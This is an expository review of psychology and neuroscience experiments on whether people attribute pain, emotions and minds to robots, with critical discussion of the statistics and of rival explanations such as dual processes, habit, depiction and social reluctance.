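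The 39 participants, all students, saw photographs of ten human and ten robot faces, all with neutral expressions. In the painful pictures, a needle penetrated the face. Participants had two seconds to rate how much pain each face was feeling, from 1 (no pain) to 5 (a lot). They rated faces with needles higher than faces without, and human faces higher than robot faces. The needle raised the ratings by almost exactly the same amount for robots as for humans, so the difference between human and robot faces was about as large without a needle.

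The researchers found no significant differences in prefrontal activity between human and robot faces, or between painful faces, which had a needle in them, and neutral ones. The method did not detect a response even to human pain, although many other studies have found one somewhere in the brain. This means the method probably can't show whether the brain responds to robot pain as it does to human pain.

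More generally, a result that is not significant leaves open a range of possible differences. When the same people see both kinds of picture, a rough 95% range for the true difference, in standard deviations, is:

observed difference ± 2/√n

For 39 people, the margin of error is about 2/√39, or 0.32. Even if the observed difference had been zero, the true difference could plausibly have been up to a third of a standard deviation in either direction. For the 15 people who looked at cut hands, the margin is about half a standard deviation (0.52). To show that two responses are practically equal, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then collect enough data to rule it out. Chin and colleagues also tested 20 places on the forehead and corrected for the number of tests, which made smaller differences harder to detect.

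The researchers mention several other possible reasons for the null result, including using subtle pictures and measuring only the prefrontal cortex. They cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues that found different responses to humanoid robots' pain in the temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other minds. The rating task may also have contributed, since participants had to judge every picture in two seconds, which might have kept the prefrontal cortex similarly active throughout.

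The researchers found a link between brain activity and personal distress, the tendency to feel anxious and uneasy when other people are in trouble. At one place on the left of the forehead, people who scored higher on this trait showed more activity in response to needles and less to neutral faces, for both humans and robots. The researchers suggest that these people may have been working harder to suppress their distress. If so, they were controlling their own discomfort, not suppressing a belief that the robot was in pain. The finding is tentative because the researchers tested four traits separately.

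#### A question that assumes a feeling

The pictures came from an online pilot survey of 63 adults. For each face, respondents gave one to five words for what the human or robot was feeling.

| Picture | Most frequent words (number of times) |
|---|---|
| Robot with needle | pain (179), fear (101), hurt (82), sad (74) |
| Human with needle | pain (167), sad (110), fear (60), hurt (51) |
| Robot, untouched | neutral (87), sad (63), alert (63), calm (60) |
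| Human, untouched | bored (83), calm (82), sad (77), neutral (66) |

People used "pain" slightly more often for robots than for humans. But asking what a robot is feeling assumes that it feels something, so respondents could hardly answer without naming a feeling. They even described untouched robots with blank faces as sad or happy. The researchers also removed answers such as "NA" as invalid, although someone who thought that robots feel nothing might well have written that.

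The survey was adequate for checking that the pictures conveyed pain. People recognised that a needle in the face stands for pain, but they could do so without thinking that the robot felt any. The later ratings were better in this respect because people could answer "no pain". But a participant who has two seconds to rate each picture in a long series may just report how painful it looks.

### Sorting words about robots

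The Implicit Association Test measures how closely people associate two pairs of categories, such as humans and robots, and good and bad. Participants sort pictures and words as fast as they can with two keys. In one part of the test, robots share a key with good words and humans share the other with bad words. In another part, the pairings are reversed. People usually respond faster when the categories that share a key seem to them to belong together. The result is a D-score:

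D = (average time with robot–good and human–bad − average time with human–good and robot–bad) / standard deviation of all times

If someone averages 820 milliseconds with the first pairing and 740 with the second, and the standard deviation is 300, then D is 80/300, or about 0.27. A positive score indicates a preference for humans.

Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, found average association test scores of 0.26 and 0.27 in two online experiments with Japanese and Dutch participants. Of the 669 people they recruited, 320 completed both the test and a questionnaire about attitudes to robots. The Japanese participants were somewhat more positive than the Dutch on parts of the questionnaire, though the parts differed between the experiments, while the association test showed no reliable difference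 between the nationalities. This suggests that what people say about robots can vary between cultures without a matching difference in their quick associations.

The test also compared robots that had human-like bodies and faces with robots that looked like machines, and showed no consistent difference. But it measured only whether people associate robots with good or bad. People can think that something feels without liking it, so a face could make them quickly see a robot as something that feels without changing their score. The Dutch list of unpleasant words included the word for pain, so a participant who was especially quick to pair robots with pain would have scored as liking robots less, whether or not they thought robots could suffer.

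Spatola and Wudarczyk (2021), in *Ascribing emotions to robots*, addressed the question more directly by adapting the test to measure associations between robots and emotions. They distinguished primary emotions, usually considered basic, such as fear and joy, from more complex secondary emotions, such as guilt. People whose associations differed less between humans and robots saw robots as warmer and felt less discomfort about them. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked people directly whether robots were likely to experience such emotions. Those who ascribed more secondary emotions to robots saw them as warmer and more competent.

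These results connect quick associations about emotion with how people see robots, but they don't show which causes the other. The test also compares associations for robots with those for humans, so a small difference may mean that a person associates robots strongly with emotion, or humans only weakly. Even a strong association doesn't show that someone is inclined to believe robots have emotions. People could be quick to pair the two because they have seen emotional robots in films such as *Star Wars*. The slow denials in the AGENCY reaction-time task could likewise reflect associations rather than an inclination to believe.

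### A robot that claims to be happy

Most of this evidence could at least indicate an inclination that people's answers conceal. An experiment by Gigandet and colleagues points in the opposite direction. They measured the N400, a negative shift in the brain's electrical activity that typically occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit, such as "socks" in "He spread the warm bread with socks." The N400 also depends on what listeners know about the speaker. For example, it is larger when a young child says she drinks wine every evening than when an adult says so.

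In a pilot study, the researchers first checked that the method works with a robot. Participants watched videos of Buddy, a small robot without arms or legs, talking about going up the Eiffel Tower by lift or by stairs. People who could see Buddy's whole body showed a larger N400 to words like "stairs", but people who saw only its head did not.

In the main study, 25 participants watched Buddy and 25 watched an actress, both with the same recorded voice. The speaker described a situation, such as being asked to help with the housework, and ended with an emotional word ("delighted") or a neutral one ("ready-to-go"). Emotional words produced a larger N400 than neutral ones in the group that watched the robot, but not in the group that watched the actress. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.013).

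Participants also rated from 0 to 100 whether the robot could feel emotions. The median was 43, and only three of the 25 gave it a zero. Gigandet and colleagues found no difference in the N400 effect between the 11 people with the lowest ratings (average 18) and the 11 with the highest (average 89; p = 0.918). They conclude that people have doubts about robots' emotions that don't show in what they say.

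This is the opposite of what the two-process explanation predicts. In their quick responses, people treated the robot's emotional words as out of place, but when they had time to answer, many granted it at least some capacity for emotion. If the result holds up, we can't assume that brain measures will show that people who publicly deny robots have feelings secretly believe they do.

The main finding, that emotional words fit a robot less well than a human, is better supported than the claim that people's beliefs make no difference. With 11 people in each group, the researchers could have detected only a large effect of belief. In one analysis, the only significant effect they report is the overall difference between the two groups, which implies that the N400 effect itself was not significant among these 22 people. They contrast the lack of a belief effect with the pilot, where people who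 thought that Buddy might have hidden limbs seemed to show a smaller effect. But that difference was not significant either (p = 0.104), so the experiments don't establish that belief matters for limbs and not for emotions.

Gigandet and colleagues count 22 of the 25 participants as believing that the robot could feel emotions, because they gave a rating above zero. But a rating of, say, 5 out of 100 is weak evidence of belief. The 11 highest ratings, all 71 or more, are better evidence, though participants gave them after hearing the robot talk about its emotions roughly 30 times, which may have raised the ratings.

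With the actress, neutral words produced a somewhat more negative wave than emotional ones. The researchers had expected no difference and attribute this one to imperfectly matched words. The mismatch doesn't explain away the robot's result, because the same words should have pushed the robot's wave in the same direction. But the actress's result contributes to the significant difference between her and the robot, so the N400 effect for the robot alone may be less secure than that comparison suggests.

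People can also find a statement surprising without thinking it false. Robots rarely say they were delighted to help with the housework, so a listener could be surprised to hear it even if they believed the robot meant it. The N400 shows that the word didn't fit the listener's expectations, but not whether they expected the robot to have no emotions or just not to talk about them. Buddy also appeared only on video and could not respond to the participants, so an inclination to ascribe emotions that depends on such responses would have had little chance to arise.

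A defender of the two-process explanation can also say that the low road inclined people to ascribe happiness to Buddy, and that the N400 reflects a conflict between that inclination and their belief that machines have no emotions. That would fit the parallel-competitive version, in which both processes run from the start. But the researchers measured the effect between 500 and 700 milliseconds after each emotional word began. If the belief about machines can have an effect that soon, it is not confined to slow, deliberate reasoning.

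## Are there two processes? Direct tests and rival explanations

The brain and body measures don't settle whether people's quick reactions to robots and their considered answers come from different processes. A more direct test is to measure both in the same people and try to change one without changing the other. Złotowski and colleagues did this in what they describe as the first empirical research on whether intuitive and reflective processing both contribute when people anthropomorphise robots.

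### A quiz with Robovie

Forty students in Japan each hosted a quiz based on the television show *Jeopardy!*, with the robot Robovie R2 as the contestant. The student read out five clues about national animals and told Robovie whether its answers were right. A hidden assistant controlled the robot, which always got three answers right and two wrong. In the emotional version, Robovie raised its hands and cried "Yippee" when it was right, and lowered its head and said "Ohh" when it was wrong. In the unemotional version, it said "I understand" in Japanese whether it was right or wrong, and moved its hands at random so that it would seem about as lively as in the emotional version.

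Robovie then asked the student to rate its performance from 1 to 100. Robovie always performed equally well, so the researchers took a higher rating as a sign that the student was treating it more as a social partner. They drew on a finding by Clifford Nass and colleagues that people rate a computer more highly when it asks for the rating itself than when another computer asks. Nass and colleagues had interpreted this as politeness.

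The researchers did not try to vary how much the students reflected until after the quiz. They then told half of them that they would have to discuss and explain their answers to the remaining questions, and told the others that their answers would be anonymous. Everyone then did a priming task. A picture of a robot appeared for a tenth of a second, followed by the silhouette of a person or an object, and the student had half a second to say which it was. If people automatically see Robovie as human-like, a glimpse of it should help them recognise a human silhouette. Finally, the students rated how human-like Robovie was and how strongly it showed each of ten traits that distinguish people from automata, such as being sociable.

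The researchers predicted that emotional behaviour would affect both the questionnaires and the priming task, while expecting to have to explain one's answers would affect only the questionnaires. They also predicted the performance ratings would be related to the priming results but not to the questionnaires, because they thought implicit ascription drives how people treat robots.

The results supported neither hypothesis. The students ascribed more human traits to the emotional Robovie (3.70 out of 7, against 3.11) and rated its performance higher (72.6 against 63.9), but they did not rate it as significantly more human-like. Expecting to explain their answers made no significant difference to any measure. Neither manipulation affected the students' results on the priming task, and those results were unrelated to their ratings of the robot's performance.

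These failures are not strong evidence against two processes. With 20 people in each group, the rough 95% margin for a difference between groups is 2√(2/20), or 0.63 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reflection. The researchers also don't report checking whether expecting a discussion made participants think harder. They question whether the priming task measured anthropomorphism, since its correlations with the other measures were weak and negative.

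The performance ratings are also hard to interpret. After people used a computer, Nass had some of them rate it on that same computer and others on a different one, but every student here gave the rating to Robovie itself. The students may have rated the cheerful robot higher simply because they enjoyed the game more.

### One significant slope

After both hypotheses failed, the researchers fitted a separate regression line for each group to see whether students who ascribed more human traits to Robovie also rated its performance higher. Among students who expected anonymity, each extra point on the trait scale went with a performance rating 7.74 points higher (p = 0.04). Among those who expected to explain themselves, the slope was −0.2 (p = 0.95).

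The researchers based their model of dual anthropomorphism on this contrast. In the model, implicit ascription arises automatically, and people report it even in a questionnaire unless they have the motivation and mental capacity to retrieve a more considered view. Even then, implicit ascription still drives responses that people don't control, and the researchers count the performance rating as one of these. In the anonymous group, the questionnaire and the performance rating would both reflect implicit ascription, so they should agree. In the other group, the questionnaire would reflect the considered view, so it should be less closely related to the rating.

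This is an ingenious interpretation, but the results do not establish that the two slopes differ. As with the brain's responses to cut hands, it is not enough that one effect is significant and the other is not. To compare the slopes directly, one divides the difference between them by its standard error:

t = (b₁ − b₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The published figures imply standard errors of roughly 3.5 and 3.1. The difference of 7.94 therefore has a standard error of about 4.7, which gives a t of about 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.1. The ratings of how human-like Robovie was offer even less support. Their slopes, 5.25 and 3.91, are close together and neither was significant, although the researchers see a similar pattern in them.

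Even if the slopes for human traits do differ, there is a simpler explanation. Someone who enjoyed the quiz may rate Robovie favourably on everything, which would link the trait scores to the performance rating. Someone who expects to explain each answer may consider each trait separately, which would weaken that link. That person is answering more carefully, but not necessarily overriding an automatic ascription. The researchers also acknowledge a problem within the model. It includes an assumption from research on attitudes that implicit ascription is hard to change, yet Robovie's emotional behaviour changed the rating that implicit ascription is supposed to drive.

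### One robot and robots in general

Fussell and colleagues (2008) found a clearer gap between how people described a robot and whether they said a robot would have feelings. Participants saw a photograph and read transcripts of a health interview by either a robot or a human. The interviewer was polite in half of the cases and impolite in the rest. Participants summarised the interview in their own words and said whether various adjectives described the interviewer. Later they answered a survey on whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings. They anthropomorphised the robot a good deal in the first two tasks, but very little in the survey.

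We would expect this if people describe a particular robot intuitively and answer general questions reflectively. But the tasks also covered different things. "Impolite" can describe an interviewer's behavior, so someone can call a machine impolite without supposing that it has feelings. It would be more informative to ask both whether this robot was annoyed and whether robots can be annoyed.

People who had read about the robot interviewer also tended to anthropomorphise robots more in the general survey. Reading a short account therefore seems to have influenced their considered opinions, which suggests that the belief that machines have no feelings is not entirely fixed.

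Takayama (2009), in *Making sense of agentic objects and teleoperation*, made a related distinction between how things seem in the moment and how they seem on reflection. She calls things "agentic objects" if people respond to them as agents in the moment but probably don't consider them agents on reflection. Her examples include robots, automatic doors and staplers. In her later chapter, she describes how a robot called PR2 brought a beer to Jon, who had helped write the code for that task. She says PR2 could feel very much like an agent even to him as it handed over the bottle.

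Similarly, a foot that has gone to sleep can feel like a separate object, although its owner knows it is part of the body. Conversely, a discreet waiter may seem like a tool in the moment, although the customer knows he is a person. These cases make it plausible that momentary impressions often differ from beliefs, and not just with robots. However, Takayama is mainly distinguishing two perspectives, and a single process could produce both. Jon may have been attending to the bottle in the moment and to the code when he thought about it later.

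Her examples also concern agency, not feeling. An automatic door responds to whoever approaches it, but few people would be tempted to think that getting jammed hurts the door. If the door does seem like an agent in the moment, this is a problem for the AGENCY model, which predicts that people would be tempted to think so.

### Having feelings and having a mind

People give mixed answers when asked directly whether a robot has a mind, so the contrast between instinct and denial is too simple. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2024) combined six studies in which 967 people watched or met Ray, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. Participants rated whether Ray had various capacities, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and said whether it had "a mind". Of the 967, 516 (53%) said yes, with the share ranging from 38% to 70% across the studies.

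Their answers were most closely related to how much they thought Ray could feel. For each extra point on the affective capacity scale, the odds of a yes were 1.76 times as high. If one person had an even chance of saying yes, someone who rated Ray one point higher would have a 64% chance, and someone who rated it two points higher would have a 76% chance. Ratings of Ray's ability to perceive and act were less strongly related to the answer (1.40 times per point), and ratings of its social and moral abilities were not significantly related (1.08).

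But some people who said that Ray had a mind gave it a low rating for feeling. In the study where 70% said yes, the average rating for affective capacity was only 2.7, so at least some of that 70% must have rated Ray below the midpoint.

Koban and Banks point out that their results fit two opposite sequences. People may quickly perceive what a robot can feel and then use that perception to decide, more slowly, whether it has a mind. Or they may quickly decide that it has a mind and then justify that decision by rating its ability to feel higher. Participants answered both questions after the encounter, so the correlation can't show which came first, or whether there were two steps at all.

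An earlier study by Banks, described by Guingrich and Graziano (2024) in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, comes closer to comparing two processes. Banks randomly assigned 469 people to one of four agents called Ray, three artificial and one human. Participants explained Ray's behaviour in five classic tests, one involving a white lie, and trained raters looked for explanations in mental terms. Participants also said directly whether Ray had a mind. They explained the behaviour of human-like machines in mental terms, but this did not correlate with whether they said the machine had a mind.

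We would expect this lack of correlation if the implicit and explicit ascriptions came from separate processes, but also if people used mental explanations merely because they are convenient, or if one of the measures was unreliable. The tests also concerned what an agent believes or intends, not whether it feels anything.

### Bad intentions in a neutral face

In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025) describe the mismatch as a conflict between two intuitions. One is the intentional stance, which the iCub experiments measured. The other is the physical stance, in which people treat a robot as a machine that works as its designers intended. On this view, seeing a robot as a machine may be as intuitive as seeing it as a person.

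The researchers first showed 60 people online photographs of 36 robots with roughly neutral faces. Participants rated the robots' expressions, then heard a positive, neutral or negative story about each robot, for example that it teaches social skills to people with autism, assembles orders at a warehouse, or reports children to the secret police. The first ratings were about the same for all three groups of robots. After the stories, participants rated the expressions of robots with negative stories 1.14 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than those of robots with neutral stories.

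In a second experiment, 30 people learned stories about 18 of the robots and then rated their faces while the researchers recorded an EEG. Three parts of the brain's response matter here:

| Time after the face appeared | What researchers associate it with | Did a negative story change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 129 to 179 milliseconds (N170) | Seeing faces and expressions | Yes |
| 220 to 350 milliseconds (early posterior negativity) | Quick emotional reaction | Not significantly |
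| 408 to 608 milliseconds (late positive potential) | More elaborate evaluation | Yes |

Maier and colleagues conclude that people quickly read mental states into a robot's face but react less emotionally than they would to a human's. If so, the machine-like response appears within about a third of a second, as a missing emotional reaction, which doesn't fit the usual division between fast ascription and slow denial. The earliest effect also depended on a story participants had learned, whereas the low road is supposed to work from simple cues.

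The missing reaction is weaker evidence than the reactions that did occur. The experiment included no human faces, so the comparison with humans relies on earlier studies. Maier and colleagues also note that many of the robots had large eyes but small mouths or none, and that this part of the response seems particularly sensitive to the mouth.

It is also unclear whether participants ascribed mental states to the robots at all. A person can see a cruel expression on a mask without thinking that the mask is cruel. Participants' average rating of the robots' behaviour was −7 on a scale from −50 (mechanistic) to 50 (intentional). The effect remained when the researchers controlled for participants' awareness of the hypothesis, which is evidence against the explanation that participants rated some faces lower because they guessed what the researchers expected.

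### What the rival explanations predict

Each of these experiments can be explained without two processes, and other explanations are also consistent with people comforting a robot and then denying that it feels anything.

| Explanation | Why people treat a robot as if it had feelings | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Two processes | Cues incline them to think that it does | They ascribe more feelings when they have less chance to reflect |
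| Social habit | They follow social rules without thinking | How they treat a robot does not depend on how much mind they ascribe to it |
| Depiction | They respond to a character that the robot portrays | They can say what is true of the character and what is true of the machine |
| Acting "as if" | They are taking part in an interaction | They ascribe little to robots that they see only in pictures |
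| Reluctance | They think that it does but don't want to say so | They ascribe more feelings when their answers are anonymous |
| Loose words | They find mental words convenient | They ascribe fewer feelings when they have to speak literally |

### Politeness out of habit

In an influential paper in 2000, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. Their participants, adults who were experienced computer users, behaved socially towards the machines but later denied seeing them as human. Nass and Moon concluded that the participants had not anthropomorphised the computers, but had responded as if to a person while knowing that the computer did not warrant it. On this account, someone may apologise to a robot mindlessly, just as they may thank a ticket machine.

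Złotowski and colleagues reply that a two-process explanation predicts these denials, because an experimenter's direct question encourages people to reflect. That is true, but the denials are compatible with both explanations. They also argue that mindless habit cannot explain why emotional behaviour improved Robovie's performance rating. This argument is weaker, because habits need a trigger, and a robot that cheers may trigger more politeness than one that says "I understand".

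Differences between people are a bigger problem for the idea that social responses are automatic. Złotowski and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Kerstin Fischer, who found that only some people talk to a robot much as they would to a person. Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi (2010), in *Receptionist or Information Kiosk*, found that half of the visitors to a university building greeted its receptionist robot before using it. They suggest that some visitors followed a script for dealing with a receptionist, while others followed one for using an information kiosk. People could have different habits, but anyone who defends the idea this way has to explain why the same robot triggers different habits in different people.

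Guingrich and Graziano propose that interacting with a human-like machine activates the same mental schema as interacting with a person, so people may later treat other people as they treated the machine. They cite a parent who said their son shouted at people when they didn't listen, because Google responds to that tone. This doesn't show that the boy thought Google had a mind, since a habit of shouting could spread to other situations without that belief.

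Habit explains greetings and polite ratings well. It explains less well why the man left Nao switched on, since his stated reason was that the robot was afraid and fear is a strong emotion.

### A character and its prop

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, observe that people know social robots are mechanical artefacts but interact with them as if they were agents. They propose that people see the robot as a depiction of an agent, much as a puppet depicts a character. When a puppet cries, the audience can agree both that the character is sad and that the puppet is a piece of cloth. Similarly, someone could comfort Nao and then deny that it feels anything without changing their mind, because they were comforting the character Nao depicts and their denial is about the machine.

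Depiction can explain answers that are hard to explain with two processes. The computing students who said that Nao could be scared had time to reflect, but they may have been answering about the character. The adults in the Washington fairness studies said that Robovie could be in an unfair situation but could not experience unfairness. They may have been judging the situation as part of the story and the experience as a matter of fact.

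The journal published the proposal with commentaries. In one, *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, Malle and Zhao (2023) distinguish the philosophical claim that robots are depictions from the psychological claim that people think of them as depictions. Only the psychological claim can explain what people ascribe to robots. A child may take a robot for a real creature even if its designer intended it to portray a character.

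Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, argues that social robots merge character and prop. In a play, a stage sword can kill the character and leave the actor unharmed. But hitting a Pleo with a hammer destroys both the character and the toy, so a person's reluctance to strike it could be about either one.

*Who's there*, another commentary, argues that people also depict social roles in all their social interactions. If so, depiction alone cannot explain why people deny that robots have feelings, because a human receptionist also plays a role and nobody concludes that she can't feel pain. The difference presumably comes from the belief that a robot is a machine.

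Some critics doubt that people need a special process for depictions. They argue that people respond in similar ways to things that aren't depictions, and that more general processes would explain both responses. The infants who followed the turn of a furry object seem to support this view, since a 12-month-old is unlikely to have understood that the object depicted an agent. Hortensius and Wiese (2023) accept much of the depiction analysis but argue that it also needs evidence about how the brain perceives robots.

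Researchers could test the depiction account by asking people separately whether the character is in pain and whether the machine is. If people see a depiction, they should find both questions easy. If they are inclined to think the robot is in pain, some should find it hard to say no about the machine. The viewer who found it difficult not to think of a kicked robot as a living creature seems to fit the second case, but that is only one person's comment about a video.

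### Acting as if, without believing

In a 2015 paper that Złotowski and colleagues discuss, Gabriella Airenti argues that people may treat objects as if they had mental states and emotions without believing that they do. She thinks the interaction is what matters. Her example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that played the part of a psychotherapist. Students and researchers from its inventor's laboratory talked to it at length, although they knew it was a program.

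Złotowski and colleagues object to this view because people ascribe human characteristics and minds to robots in images and videos. They reason that if the view were correct, people would not anthropomorphise pictures, because nobody interacts with a picture. They suggest that interaction gives people an opportunity to show anthropomorphic responses but isn't necessary for those responses.

This objection only partly succeeds. Many of the ascriptions to pictures come from questionnaires, and people may give a robot moderate ratings simply because someone asked them to rate it. When viewers of the Boston Dynamics clips rated whether the robots could feel pain, most said no or close to it, which fits Airenti's view quite well.

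The Pleo result is a better objection, since playing with the toy beforehand made no difference to how people reacted to a video of it being tortured. But their reactions don't show that they believed it was suffering, so the result is evidence against the claim that interaction matters, not against the claim that people act "as if" a robot feels without believing it does.

ELIZA's users also show why Airenti's view is hard to separate from the two-process explanation. They understood the program and kept talking to it. They may have felt inclined to think that it understood them and dismissed the thought, or they may have enjoyed the conversation without any such inclination. They would behave the same way in both cases.

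### Answers that people don't like to give

People may also think that a robot has feelings but not say so. Koban and Banks suggest that participants in the early computer experiments may have denied ascribing a mind to the computer because they realised that they had broken a norm by being sociable to a rudimentary machine. If the norm weakens as machines become more capable, people should become more willing to admit that they ascribe minds to them. The finding that 53% of participants said Ray had a mind is consistent with this, but they may simply have been more impressed by Ray than earlier participants were by a computer terminal.

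Guingrich and Graziano likewise suggest that people may classify a machine as machine-like to conform to a social norm, even though the schema the machine activates during an interaction contradicts that classification. This explanation combines social reluctance with two processes. A purely social explanation needs only one process, in which people form an opinion and then decide whether to share it.

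The quiz with Robovie inadvertently bears on this question. To make some students reflect, the researchers told them to expect a discussion, and they promised the others anonymity. Expecting a discussion should have made students more careful, but also more anxious about looking foolish. If those students had ascribed fewer human traits to Robovie, we couldn't have told whether reflection or embarrassment was responsible. The difference between the groups was not significant, so the experiment supports neither explanation, but it was too small to rule out either.

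Reluctance also doesn't convincingly explain answers given in private. The viewers who rated Spot's capacity for pain had little reason to be embarrassed by a number on a scale. Many people who deny that a robot feels anything also willingly admit that they felt sorry for it, which they would presumably hide if they were worried about seeming sentimental.

### Mental words that need not mean a mind

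Złotowski and colleagues point out that people who develop robots regularly describe them in human terms while knowing that the machines have no emotions, and see this as implicit anthropomorphism. However, an engineer who says that a robot "wants" to turn left may just be using shorthand for what its software is about to do. Fussell's participants could have used many such expressions in their summaries, which would explain why they seemed to anthropomorphize one robot in their own words more than they did robots in general in a survey.

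Loose speech can't explain why people hesitate to hit a robot with a hammer, or why negative stories affect the brain's response to a robot's face. People are also selective about which mental words they accept. They tend to agree that Jimmy saw red and to deny that he felt pain, although both verbs could be figures of speech. A defender of the loose speech explanation can reply that "saw" is more useful for describing what Jimmy did.

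Words for emotions are also ambiguous because "sad" can describe a robot's expression as well as an emotional state. Researchers could tell participants who call a robot sad to disregard its expression, and then ask whether the robot itself is sad. If most said no, they had probably been describing its expression. If most still said yes, they would be ascribing sadness to the robot, or to the character they take it to portray.
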